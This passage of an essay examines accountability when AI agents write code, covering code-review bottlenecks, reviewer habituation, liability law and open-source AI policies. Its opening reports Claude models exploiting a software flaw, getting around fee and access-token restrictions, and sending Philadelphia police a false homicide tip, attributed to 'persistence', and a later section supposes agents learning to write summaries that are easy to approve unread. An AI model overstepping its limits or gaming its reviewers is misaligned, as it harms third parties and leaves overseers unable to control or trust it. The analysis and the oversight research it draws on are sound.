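Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers less serious behavior than the break-ins. In one case, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and in others it got around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token. The best-known case began on July 18, when Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. The model was in a test that had it invent and carry out tasks on random web pages.

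Anthropic found two kinds of cause. One was a gap in the instructions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that the instructions told Claude not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The other, which Anthropic saw in most of the cases, was what it calls "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around the obstacle instead of stopping. Adding a sentence to the instructions can close the gap about forms, but persistence is harder to remove because it is a tendency of the model, and the next obstacle will be one the instructions don't cover.

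Anthropic responded mainly with containment. It cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behavior, and it built a tool that blocked all the described cases in the company's tests. It is also moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems. According to Bot Mutiny, the company acknowledged that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developer intends, is not yet enough on its own.

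Anthropic discovered the false tip on September 28, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police in October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticized the company for the delay. Their complaint is about people and monitoring, so explaining the model's behavior does not address it. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification. His point applies to all three cases, because in each the public explanation came mainly from the company whose product was involved.

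### Answering to colleagues

Before any failure, developers already answer to the colleagues who review their code. *Accountability in Code Review* (Alami, Jensen and Ernst, 2025) examined this through 16 interviews, followed by group sessions in which engineers reviewed code with peers and then with the help of an AI model. The engineers took responsibility for quality because of their personal standards, professional integrity, pride in their code and concern for their reputation. Once a peer review began, the group came to share the author's sense of responsibility. AI reviewers disrupted this shared responsibility because an engineer can't be accountable to a model.

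*Engagement in Code Review* (Alami et al., 2025), a companion analysis, likens accountability among peers to a social contract. With an AI reviewer, accountability became individual, and the engineers answered only to their own professional standards. Those standards may be enough for a conscientious engineer with time to spare. They are a weaker safeguard under a deadline, because showing sloppy work to a program does not bring the embarrassment or loss of standing that showing it to a colleague would.

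These small qualitative studies examined what engineers said and did in arranged sessions where AI reviewed human code, and they did not count defects. When an agent writes the code, the likely effect is different but related, in that the reviewer has no colleague to share responsibility with and may not feel that the code is theirs to defend. Some volunteer projects address this by requiring a named person to sign for every contribution. A company could similarly name, in each pull request, an employee who can explain why the change exists and who will join the inquiry if it fails. This is useful only if that employee has time to understand the change, since otherwise the company has only decided in advance whom to blame.

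### Striking off a person and suing a firm

Medicine has two remedies when a surgeon harms a patient. A medical board can bar the surgeon from practicing anywhere in its territory, though this does not compensate the patient. A court can order the hospital to pay damages, which compensates the patient and gives the hospital a reason to be careful, but leaves the surgeon free to work elsewhere. Software has relied on damages, and only to a degree, because suppliers' contracts commonly limit what a customer can recover.

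The nearest equivalent to revoking an agent's license is withdrawing the model. A vendor can do that for all its customers at once, faster and more completely than a state board can do anything similar. But the decision belongs to the vendor, which earns money from the model. The store can only stop using the agent, while its competitors go on using the same model. So of the four jobs of a license, revocation by an outside authority is among the hardest for a company to copy with its own controls.

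Liability carries over more easily, since the law can hold a firm responsible whether an employee or a program made the mistake. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had received wrong information about bereavement fares from the chatbot on its website. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

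The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, will make claims over software easier. It covers products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. A manufacturer therefore gains little by arguing that an agent wrote the faulty line and that its staff reviewed it properly. It is less clear whether the agent's supplier would share the liability, because a coding agent is a tool for making the product and not obviously part of it.

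The directive covers only death, injury, property damage, and the loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial losses, so a customer whom the store overcharged would need another legal route. So would a European business that lost its database as Lemkin did, because it used the data professionally. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

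Liability can also work against the amnesty. An employer that promises not to punish an engineer for a candid account can't guarantee that a court will never see it. Under the directive, once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the postmortem and an agent's transcripts. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise engineers to write less down. Destroying records is also risky, because the court can presume the product was defective if the company fails to produce the evidence.

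## What happens when changes arrive faster than people can review them

Reviews, second approvals and postmortems take people's time. The fifth premise of the ordinary-contributor argument is that reviewers can keep pace with incoming changes, but agents can now write changes faster than people can read them. Boonstra (2026), a software engineer in Google Cloud's Office of the CTO, reports that the team's bottleneck moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it.

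### A queue at the online store

Suppose the online store's reviewers can handle 10 changes a day. If changes arrive at random and reviews take a random amount of time, queueing theory gives the average time between submitting a change and finishing its review:

mean time in days = 1 / (10 − changes arriving per day)

| Changes arriving per day | Mean time until the review is finished |
|---|---|
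| 8 | Half a day |
| 9 | 1 day |
| 9.5 | 2 days |
| 9.9 | 10 days |
| 10 or more | Grows without limit |

At 8 changes a day, the reviewers have a fifth of their capacity to spare, so they can catch up after a busy morning. At 9.5, they have a twentieth, and one bad day leaves a backlog that takes a long time to clear. A 19 percent increase in the store's changes thus quadruples the average time a change takes to get through review.

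The formula assumes that changes arrive independently and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. It also assumes a single team of reviewers that takes changes in order, never tires and never sends anything back. Waits get longer if agents submit changes in bursts, and shorter if both arrivals and reviews are regular. But the limit does not depend on these details, since a team that can review 10 changes a day will fall behind if 11 arrive each day.

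To keep up with reviews, the store could have authors submit fewer changes, assign more reviewers, or have reviewers read each change more quickly. It could also let some changes skip human review, as Meta does with some low-risk changes. If managers choose none of these, reviewers will probably skim changes to keep up.

### One company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company set its engineers a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests each merged per month within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI coding tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the results using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

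The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90 percent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same months and estimate that AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. The figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

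Pull requests across the company increased 3.1-fold while reviewers increased 1.5-fold, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Only silent approval, without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |

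People wrote more reviews in total, which these shares don't show. Twenty-one percent of a volume 3.1 times as large is about 1.7 times as many commented reviews as before, which roughly matches the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals. It seems that each person kept up about the same amount of discussion and silently approved the additional changes, though some may have read the code closely first. By the same arithmetic, about nine times as many pull requests as before had no human review.

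Removing changes from the human review queue did not speed up the changes that stayed in it. In 2025 the 90th-percentile time from first edit to merge rose to a peak of about 66 hours across all merged pull requests, then fell. For those with a commented human review, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the increase.

This is one company with a generous AI budget and a public target for merged pull requests. A reviewer who delayed a change also slowed growth in the number management used to judge progress, which may have encouraged quick approvals.

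### What flat reverts can and cannot show

The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly at He and colleagues' company. Developers would probably have reverted more changes if thinner review had let many serious faults through. In the week after an AI-labeled change was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. Authors were therefore busier overall, not disproportionately busy with repairs. LeadDev reports that a separate study compared 24 organizations that used Cursor's coding agent with eight that did not, and also found more merges and no significant rise in reverts soon afterward.

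This is fairly good evidence against a sudden, large increase in serious faults. If a change stops customers from paying, someone will probably revert it within hours, no matter who reviewed it.

A flat revert rate can still mean more failures. Suppose the store used to merge 100 changes a month and revert two, and now merges 310 and reverts six. The rate is still about 2 percent, but customers encounter three times as many faults. The rate also leaves out faults that developers don't notice and those they repair with a new change, which they often do instead of reverting. Nobody would quickly notice a duplicate function or a tax bill that was a cent too low, and fewer people may notice such faults as fewer people read the code.

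Another possibility is that human review never prevented many reverts. Most of the review comments that Bacchelli and Bird classified did not concern defects, so a company that cut back on comments could lose mostly readability and shared knowledge, neither of which affects the revert count. Or the automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. The company's data fit all of these explanations.

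A company could randomly select, say, one in twenty of the changes that would have skipped human review and have someone who knows the code read them carefully. It could then use the faults found to estimate what faults are getting through in the other changes, without waiting for customers to discover them.

### Growing trust or fading attention

A heavy workload is one reason reviewers approve changes without comment. Another is habituation, in which a person responds less to something as it is repeated. A reviewer who found nothing wrong with an agent's last fifty pull requests may barely read the next one.

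Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for this in AIDev, the public collection of agents' pull requests that Duma and colleagues also used. They compared each person's earlier and later reviews for 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 of these pull requests. The 11,429 reviews covered about seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. About half of the reviewers became more approving, and just over a quarter became less so.

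Reviewers also left 22 percent fewer comments on specific lines in the last tenth of their experience than in the first, down from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, and Yu and colleagues think this was mostly waiting.

They consider habituation the best explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They argue that reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents would have approved more but kept inspecting as closely. This argument is weak because an approval usually needs fewer comments than a request for changes, so comments would fall as approvals rose under either explanation. Reviewers with good reason to trust an author can also sensibly spend less time on that author's work.

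Their comparison with human authors is more useful because it suggests that reviewers had not become more lenient in general. In the same projects, approval of people's pull requests fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June. Agents' pull requests did not get smaller either, which rules out one simple reason they might have become easier to approve. But the agents' code may have improved, since the agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. They found that approval was more closely related to a reviewer's experience than to the calendar date, but each reviewer gains experience as the months pass, so the two are hard to separate.

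The explanations lead to different predictions for when an agent gets worse. A reviewer whose trust depends on the agent's results will start reading closely again, but a habituated reviewer may not notice. The difference matters most when a vendor has replaced the model behind a familiar account. The study covers public projects, some run by volunteers, so reviewers at companies may behave differently.

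### Heavier loads and authors who cannot explain

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports how reviewers' work has changed at a large multinational software company. The researchers interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads. In July and August 2026 they surveyed a random sample of the company's reviewers and used 2,590 responses. The table shows how respondents compared the present with the time before AI-assisted coding. A few hundred people answered each question.

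| Problem | More than before | Less than before |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty keeping up with reviews | 56% | 22% |
| Changes that were too large | 60% | 13% |
| Pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Authors unable to explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| Descriptions without the needed context | 20% | 47% |
| The same kinds of mistakes in several pull requests | 24% | 32% |

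The row about authors bears on the fourth premise, that someone can explain a change. Twenty-four percent of respondents said that in at least half of their recent reviews, the author could not explain the change. One interviewee described asking authors about a choice and hearing, "AI just did this and I left it like that." Another had tried to coach an agent through the pull request's author, who did little more than pass the comments along. Naming a human author for each pull request therefore does not ensure that anyone understands it.

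Descriptions improved anyway, perhaps because agents routinely write them. Interviewees complained that these descriptions often left out the reason for a change.

Of those surveyed, 82 percent had also used AI for their own reviews, 78 percent of those asked thought it had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68 percent thought it had made them faster. But none of Newman and colleagues' four measures of AI use and exposure was associated with less difficulty keeping up, and people who had used AI for their reviews reported slightly more difficulty.

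This result suggests that a company can't solve the problem just by buying an AI reviewer. Checking an AI reviewer's comments takes time too, and more than half of respondents said that in at least half of their reviews the comments missed important issues. But the result doesn't show that AI review is useless, because overloaded reviewers have the most reason to try it and we don't know how they would have coped without it. One interviewee had built a review agent because the alternative was spending eight hours a day on reviews.

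The survey had a response rate of 9 percent, and people with complaints about review may have been more likely to respond. The interviews were also more negative than the survey on some points. Interviewees said that authors and their agents kept repeating mistakes, while survey respondents said this happened less often than before. Interviewees had heavier loads, and many worked with older code, so they may have seen the worst cases.

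### Too many changes or worse drafts?

More reviewers would help if the main problem is the number of changes. If the changes have become worse, it would make more sense to fix them before submission.

Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) has the largest set of evidence on this. It compares firms before and after they adopted AI coding tools, using records from Jellyfish, which sells tools for measuring engineering work. Because firms adopted at different times, those that had not yet adopted show what would probably have happened without the tools. The sample has changed with each version of the paper. Jellyfish described 500 companies and 100,000 engineers in a preliminary version, and the August version had 718 firms. *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), a German podcast episode from Software Architektur im Stream, gives 655 firms and 720,542 developers for the November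 version. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) summarizes the November results.

| Change after a firm adopted agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Finished tasks | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline significant |

In both versions, firms wrote much more code but finished only slightly more work. The November version, which covers five more months, also reports that the time from submission to approval rose 56.1 percent and that reviewers left 38.6 percent more comments per change. Firms moved labor toward the bottleneck, putting an estimated 43.4 percent more into review and 22.7 percent less into coding. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly.

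Woodruff had argued two days earlier that most teams turn review into a rubber stamp, but retracted the claim after reading the paper. Woodruff now thinks the bottleneck shows that review is working as a control, because reviewers are catching bad changes and sending them back. This view fits the averages better than the story of He and colleagues' company does. But an average over 655 firms can include some where reviewers read more carefully and others where they stopped reading. Woodruff also notes that firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most, and that bug report counts are a poor guide to outages.

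Active review took 58.5 percent longer. Growth in the number of changes would make each one wait longer for a reviewer, but it would not lengthen the review itself. Larger changes explain little of the increase, since lines grew 44 percent and pull requests 35.7 percent, which makes the average pull request only about 6 percent longer. The August version also reports that a larger share of changes needed revision. All this suggests that the drafts got worse, at least in the sense that they needed more work from reviewers.

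The volume of changes could also lengthen measured review time, because time counted as active review may include pauses while a busy reviewer attends to something else. At their company, He and colleagues found that AI-labeled changes took about 20 percent longer from first human review to merge and received about 9 percent more comments, but went through no more rounds of revision. The extra time therefore seems more likely to come from code being harder to understand than from code repeatedly failing review. Some firms may also have made their reviews stricter. One of the 21 people Chen and Stratton interviewed described a new rule, introduced after outages, that required senior approval for AI-generated code.

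Chen and Stratton include both productivity and draft quality in their model, and the store's queue shows why the two are hard to treat separately. If reviewers send some changes back and have to read them again, the formula becomes:

mean time in days = 1 / (capacity × (1 − share sent back) − changes arriving per day)

| The store, starting from 8 changes a day | Mean time |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.5 days |
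| 10% more changes arrive | 0.8 days |
| Each reading takes 10% longer | 0.9 days |
| One reading in ten sends the change back | 1 day |
| All three at once | Grows without limit |

Any one of these would annoy reviewers, but together they overwhelm them. A firm could therefore have a serious bottleneck even without a dramatic shift in the number or quality of changes.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar gap between code and releases. The data cover more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, according to MIT Sloan. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two have equal weight in the standard production formula with that elasticity, then

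output = (½ × AI effort⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI and human effort each start at one unit, doubling AI effort alone raises output by 21 percent, and even unlimited AI effort raises it by only 26 percent. The equal weights on AI and human effort are illustrative, and the elasticity of substitution between the two could change as agents take over more of the human stages.

Chen and Stratton also simulate software output over the next five years. Woodruff reports that in their simulation, output rises 57.8 percent by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and 341.4 percent if review speeds up as fast as coding. The exact figures deserve little weight because they are model projections, but the large gap between them gives managers a strong reason to speed up review. Time to approval can fall because reviewers understand changes sooner, but it also falls if they stop trying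 to understand them.

### Reviewers out of practice

The store's reviewers could always handle 10 changes a day, but real capacity can shrink. In Chen and Stratton's November version, people who already knew the code did 82.8 percent of reviews. A new employee therefore adds little capacity at first, and if agents write most of the code while people approve it silently, fewer employees will get to know it.

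Reviewers see some signs of this. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 62 percent agreed that their exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring than before, and 19 percent disagreed. Half said review had become less valuable for learning new ways to code. Forty-three percent agreed that it had become less valuable for keeping up their understanding of the code, and 38 percent disagreed.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision needs. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation. An operator who rarely does a task loses skill at it and loses track of what the system is doing, but must still take over when the automation fails, which tends to be in the hardest cases. An engineer at the store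 who has not written refund code for two years may forget how refunds interact with gift cards, and so miss an agent's mistake in handling them.

Mitchell and colleagues also worry that if a vendor treats a user's approval as a sign of success in training, an agent could learn from tired users to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve without careful review. They do not show that this has happened.

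Their position paper reports no new experiments. Much of its evidence comes from other fields or from short studies, including one that measured brain activity while people wrote essays with AI. This is weak evidence about whether an engineer can still find a fault after several years of reviewing agents' work. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that someone must authorize. That difference makes supervising an agent harder, but it does not prove that people can't learn to do it.

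Skill loss also calls for different remedies than habituation. A habituated reviewer can still find the fault if something makes them look closely, so a break or a change of task may be enough. A reviewer who has forgotten how refunds work needs practice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks and regular work without AI. They also suggest moving people between tasks, and Yu and colleagues suggest limiting how many of an agent's pull requests any one reviewer handles.

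Rotation has a drawback in code review, because reviewers give more useful comments on code they know. Sending the refund specialist to review the search page would relieve boredom but waste the specialist's knowledge of the refund code. The specialist would probably do better to stay with refunds and alternate between reviewing agents' changes and writing some refund code by hand.

Planting known errors is the most informative of their suggestions. The store could insert 20 mistakes into changes over a few months, count how many the reviewers find, and remove the rest before release. If the share they find falls over time while the errors stay equally difficult, attention or skill is declining, whatever reviewers believe about the agent. The store would need a fairly large sample, since finding 16 of 20 errors is consistent with a true detection rate from about 58 to 92 percent. Mitchell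 and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may focus on improving their scores if managers use them for appraisals.

### The remedies reviewers rate highest

Newman and colleagues asked which practices other than AI review had helped most, letting each respondent choose up to two.

| Practice | Had used or seen it | Chose it as most helpful | Likely effect on the queue |
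|---|---|---|---|
| Authors check their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% | Fewer changes arrive, and fewer come back |
| Authors explain the purpose of the change and their decisions | 36% | 26% | Quicker reading |
| The company writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% | Quicker reading and better drafts |
| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% | More time for review |
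| Changes must be ready before review, for example by passing tests | 41% | 15% | Fewer changes come back |
| Reviewers refuse changes above a certain size | 18% | 11% | Quicker reading of each change |
| The company assigns more people or hours | 31% | 11% | More capacity |

These are opinions, and nobody measured whether the practices improved reviews. Common practices also had an advantage, because people are more likely to favor something they have seen. Training in code review is an exception, since only 12 percent had come across it but 10 percent chose it.

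The options reviewers favored mostly shift work from the reviewer to the author, which makes sense if worse drafts are part of the problem. An author who finds a mistake before submitting saves the reviewer from reading the change twice, and the person who requested a change can explain it much faster than a stranger can work out why it exists. Reviewers ranked assigning more people lower, perhaps because those people would first have to learn the code. This ranking is partly what one would expect from reviewers, and an author might prefer more reviewers.

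Self-review also limits how fast changes arrive. Engineers who must read every line before submitting it can submit changes only as fast as they can read them, so authors and reviewers again work under the same limit, as they did before agents began to write the code. This gives up some of the speed that agents offer, so many teams have an AI tool check the code before submission instead. The tool removes some mistakes, but engineers can still submit code that nobody has read.

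## How open-source projects decide whose changes to read

An open-source project, unlike a company, can't order the people who send it changes to read their own code first, or dismiss those who don't. Anyone with an account may submit a change, and the project often knows nothing else about the sender. No employer has screened the author or will pay for any damage the change causes. Many reviewers are volunteers working in their spare time. Open source is the hardest test of the ordinary-contributor argument because a project that welcomes strangers has little to rely on except its checks on each change.

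### Cheap to send, slow to judge

A stranger who wanted to fix a bug in an unfamiliar program used to spend hours or days learning how it worked. That effort kept many careless people away, although nobody had designed it as a control. An agent can now do the work in minutes, but a maintainer still has to judge the result:

time spent per accepted change = time to judge one submission / share of submissions worth accepting

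If a project takes half an hour to judge each submission and half of the submissions are worth accepting, it spends an hour on review for each change it accepts. That rises to ten hours if only one in twenty is worth accepting.

The curl project, which maintains a data-transfer program, had this problem with security reports. From 2019 it paid people who found real vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in January 2026 that the share of reports describing a real flaw had fallen from above 15 percent in earlier years to below 5 percent in 2025. The maintainers therefore went from judging fewer than seven reports per real flaw to more than 20. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of that month.

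The decision makes sense from the sender's side of the calculation:

expected gain from a report = chance that the project accepts it × reward − cost of producing it

With a $500 reward, a report with a 2 percent chance of acceptance is worth an average of $10 to its sender. That is too little to justify a day's work but more than enough to justify a few minutes of an agent's time. Removing the reward gives careless senders much less reason to try, but careful researchers also lose their pay, and some people will still send poor reports in the hope of getting credit. Most projects can't use this remedy because they never paid for contributions.

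Volunteers can also leave. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that a reviewer for Linux, the operating system kernel, gave up the role because poor AI-written patches wasted so much time. But agents also send Linux useful work. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*, Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, credited AI fixes with most of the progress in a recent version. One part of the kernel received more AI-written fixes than bug reports. A project that refuses everything from agents would lose fixes like these.

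### Debian's vote

Debian, a volunteer project that assembles a complete operating system, let its 1,045 developers vote on the question in August 2026. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) sets out eight proposals, which voters ranked along with "none of the above." The winner, "Responsible Use of Generative AI," beat every other option in head-to-head comparisons.

The winning text largely turns the ordinary-contributor argument into a rule. It describes generative AI as "neither exempt from nor subject to special rules" beyond the project's usual standards. Debian expects contributors to understand, review and test what they submit, and they remain accountable for it. It encourages but does not require them to disclose their use of AI. Anyone planning automated changes to many packages should first seek agreement, and a human must oversee the process and answer for it. The contributor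 is always a person, so the agent has no standing of its own.

The vote was less one-sided than the result suggests. A complete ban would have amended Debian's Social Contract, its founding statement of principles, so it needed three votes in favor for each vote against. It got 144 in favor and 257 against. But a proposal to refuse AI output, while still letting contributors use AI for research, beat "none of the above" by 213 to 192. The winning text beat its closest rival, under which contributors should disclose substantial AI use, by 203 to 148. The rival also set other conditions, so that margin doesn't measure opinion on disclosure alone.

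Debian can have a relaxed rule partly because it already screens the people who upload packages. To become a Debian developer, an applicant needs the support of an existing developer, proof of identity, and satisfactory answers to questions about the project's principles and technical procedures. Someone without upload rights has to find a developer to sponsor each package. The rule therefore applies mostly to work by people Debian has screened, or work that one of them has agreed to upload.

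### A signature that only a human can give

Linux contributors usually email their changes as patches, which serve the same purpose as pull requests. Each patch carries a "Signed-off-by" line with the sender's name and email address. By adding this line, the sender certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a statement that the sender wrote the change or has the right to submit it under the project's copyright terms. Linux introduced the certificate in 2004, after a lawsuit over the ownership of code in the kernel. Maintainers who pass a patch along add their own lines, which leaves a public record of everyone who handled it.

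The DCO certifies the sender's right to submit code, not their skill. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* also requires the person who signs to review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. It bars agents from adding the Signed-off-by line themselves, because only humans can legally certify the DCO.

An agent also must not send anything itself. If it finds a nontrivial bug, it must try to write a program that triggers it. If the bug turns out not to be real, the agent must stop. Otherwise it must write and test a fix, and state what it could not check. These steps move work from the maintainer back to the sender.

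The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* adds that contributors must understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. Linux has one rule about who signs patches, but each maintainer decides how to treat tool-generated ones, including whether to read them. One maintainer may handle them like any other patch, while another may demand extra tests, review them after human-written patches or reject them.

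### The disclosure tag that Linux gave up

Linux also tried to make contributors label AI-assisted patches. An early version of the kernel documentation called for an "Assisted-by" tag that named the agent and its model version. A later version called only for the word "LLM" (large language model), and the current version does not call for the tag at all.

Layton (2026), a kernel developer, argued in a July email that many people tried to follow the rule but not everyone did, and that the tags gave AI companies free advertising. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, replied that he did not care which product people named, but wanted to know whether they had used a language model because that affected how he reviewed the patch. Another maintainer, Vlastimil Babka, thought the rule was unenforceable because people could deny using AI (quoted in Stoakes, 2026).

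By October, Kroah-Hartman supported dropping the tag. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10 percent of 18,533 commits (recorded changes) in a forthcoming version carried it, although developers believed that AI use was much more common. Reviewers could therefore infer little from a missing tag. If AI had helped with 40 percent of the commits, for example, a third of the untagged ones would have been AI-assisted.

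The tag may also have discouraged honesty. Maintainers may give AI-assisted patches lower priority, so contributors who disclose AI use can wait longer than those who hide it. The kernel developer Laurent Pinchart argued that clear expectations are useful even if some people ignore them. Torvalds objected to rules against using particular tools and thought developers should be judged on whether they understand their work.

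Linux's guidelines still ask contributors to describe the tools they used and, where practical, the prompts. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes a report by the news site LWN that maintainers want this information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches, rather than in the permanent changelog. The post argues that nobody will then be able to tell easily whether AI introduced a defect. Public mailing-list archives reduce this problem, since an investigator can still look up the cover letter, but tracing a fault will take longer, and counting AI-related faults across the whole kernel will be much harder.

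### A human in the loop, or no AI at all

LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, adopted a policy in January 2026 that lets contributors use any tool as long as there is a "human in the loop." Contributors must review all AI-generated code and text before asking anyone else to review it, and must be able to answer questions about it. The project expects people to label contributions with substantial AI-generated content. It also bans agents that act in its public spaces without a person's approval, including tools that post review comments on their own.

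LLVM judges a contribution by whether it is worth more to the project than the time needed to review it. A correct change can fail this test. If an agent corrects the spacing in 300 files and a maintainer needs a day to check that nothing else changed, the change is probably worth less than the maintainer's day.

Gentoo, another volunteer-built operating system, has banned contributions made with AI language tools since April 2024. Its council cited concerns about copyright, quality and ethics, and left room to reconsider if a tool appeared that did not raise them. Supporters of the Debian proposal to ban AI, which drew on Gentoo's policy, admitted that enforcement could be difficult and said they would trust contributors to comply in good faith. A ban therefore depends on honesty as much as a disclosure rule does, but it gives a maintainer grounds to close an obviously AI-written pull request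 without first showing that the code is wrong.

| | Debian | Linux | LLVM | Gentoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May AI write the change? | Yes | Yes, but a maintainer may refuse it | Yes, if a person reads it before others do | No |
| Disclosure | Encouraged | Expected, but no tag | Expected for substantial AI content | Does not arise |
| Understanding | Required | Required | Required | Not part of the ban |
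| Signature | The uploader's digital signature | A human's sign-off | No special signature for AI | A human's sign-off |
| Standing needed to submit | Upload rights or a sponsor for packages | None | None | None |

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a count by Hora and Robbes that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub. Of these policies, 78 percent allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74 percent required human involvement, and 51 percent required disclosure.

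### What reviewers want from strangers

Written policies don't show how reviewers choose what to read. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports a University of Saskatchewan survey of 239 code reviewers in 31 countries. The researchers recruited them through LinkedIn and by emailing reviewers from projects with known agent activity and from other established open-source projects. Seventy-eight percent had reviewed at least 10 pull requests that they believed AI had largely written.

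The researchers asked how likely each person was to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its automated tests. Respondents answered once for human-written changes and once for AI-written ones. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely" for five of the eight kinds of change.

| Kind of change | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
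| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| Reorganizing code without changing what it does | 52% | 20% |
| Improving performance | 23% | 12% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

The largest drop was for reorganized code. Passing tests cannot fully show that such a change left everything else alone, so reviewers have to rely more on the author. Most reviewers wanted an explanation for security-sensitive code, whoever wrote it. The differences probably overstate the effect of AI authorship, because the question about AI-written changes always came second and emphasized human explanation more.

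The first premise of the ordinary-contributor argument is that review judges the change and not its author. These answers are evidence against that premise, at least as a description of what reviewers do. Only 19 percent said they applied the same entry criteria regardless of who wrote the change. Before reviewing an AI-written pull request, 67 percent wanted it to pass its tests, 57 percent wanted a clear description, and 42 percent wanted evidence that a known human would maintain the code. Sixty-five percent would postpone or skip one with a vague, generic description. Reviewers could reasonably ask human authors for all of this too.

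In written answers, many respondents described review as an exchange of effort. They explained and taught more when the contributor had clearly worked on the change. One thought it unfair when AI "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour." The researchers use the term "reviewability debt" for the explaining and checking that reviewers have to do when the contributor has not. A few respondents disagreed and said that only quality and ownership should matter.

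The survey recorded what people said they would do, and some questions mentioned "low-effort" AI submissions, which may have invited complaints. Respondents may also have wanted to seem fair. Only 13 percent said they would close a suspected AI-assisted pull request from a passing newcomer because it looked like unedited AI output. Yet the researchers cite a study of project policies in which aggressive closure was the most common countermeasure. The projects that write such policies may also be the ones with the heaviest loads.

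### Vouching for people

Some projects now decide whether to admit a person before looking at any code. In February 2026 Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, released Vouch, a system that keeps a list of trusted accounts in a project's repository. He reasoned that the effort of writing a change used to filter out many poor contributions, and that AI had removed this filter.

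Hashimoto's own project, the terminal program Ghostty, uses Vouch. Newcomers first describe their proposed change in a public discussion, in their own words. If a maintainer is satisfied, the maintainer posts a command that adds the newcomer's account to a list, and the newcomer may then open pull requests. Software can close pull requests from accounts that are not on the list. A maintainer can also "denounce" an account, which blocks it. Projects can use one another's lists, so one maintainer's decision to accept or block someone may apply in several projects.

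In the same month, GitHub introduced a blunter option that lets a project limit pull requests to collaborators (people who already have permission to change its code) or turn them off altogether. Neither idea is entirely new, since the database SQLite has long published its code for anyone to use while accepting almost no outside changes.

These schemes do bring back a check on persons, but they do only part of what a license does:

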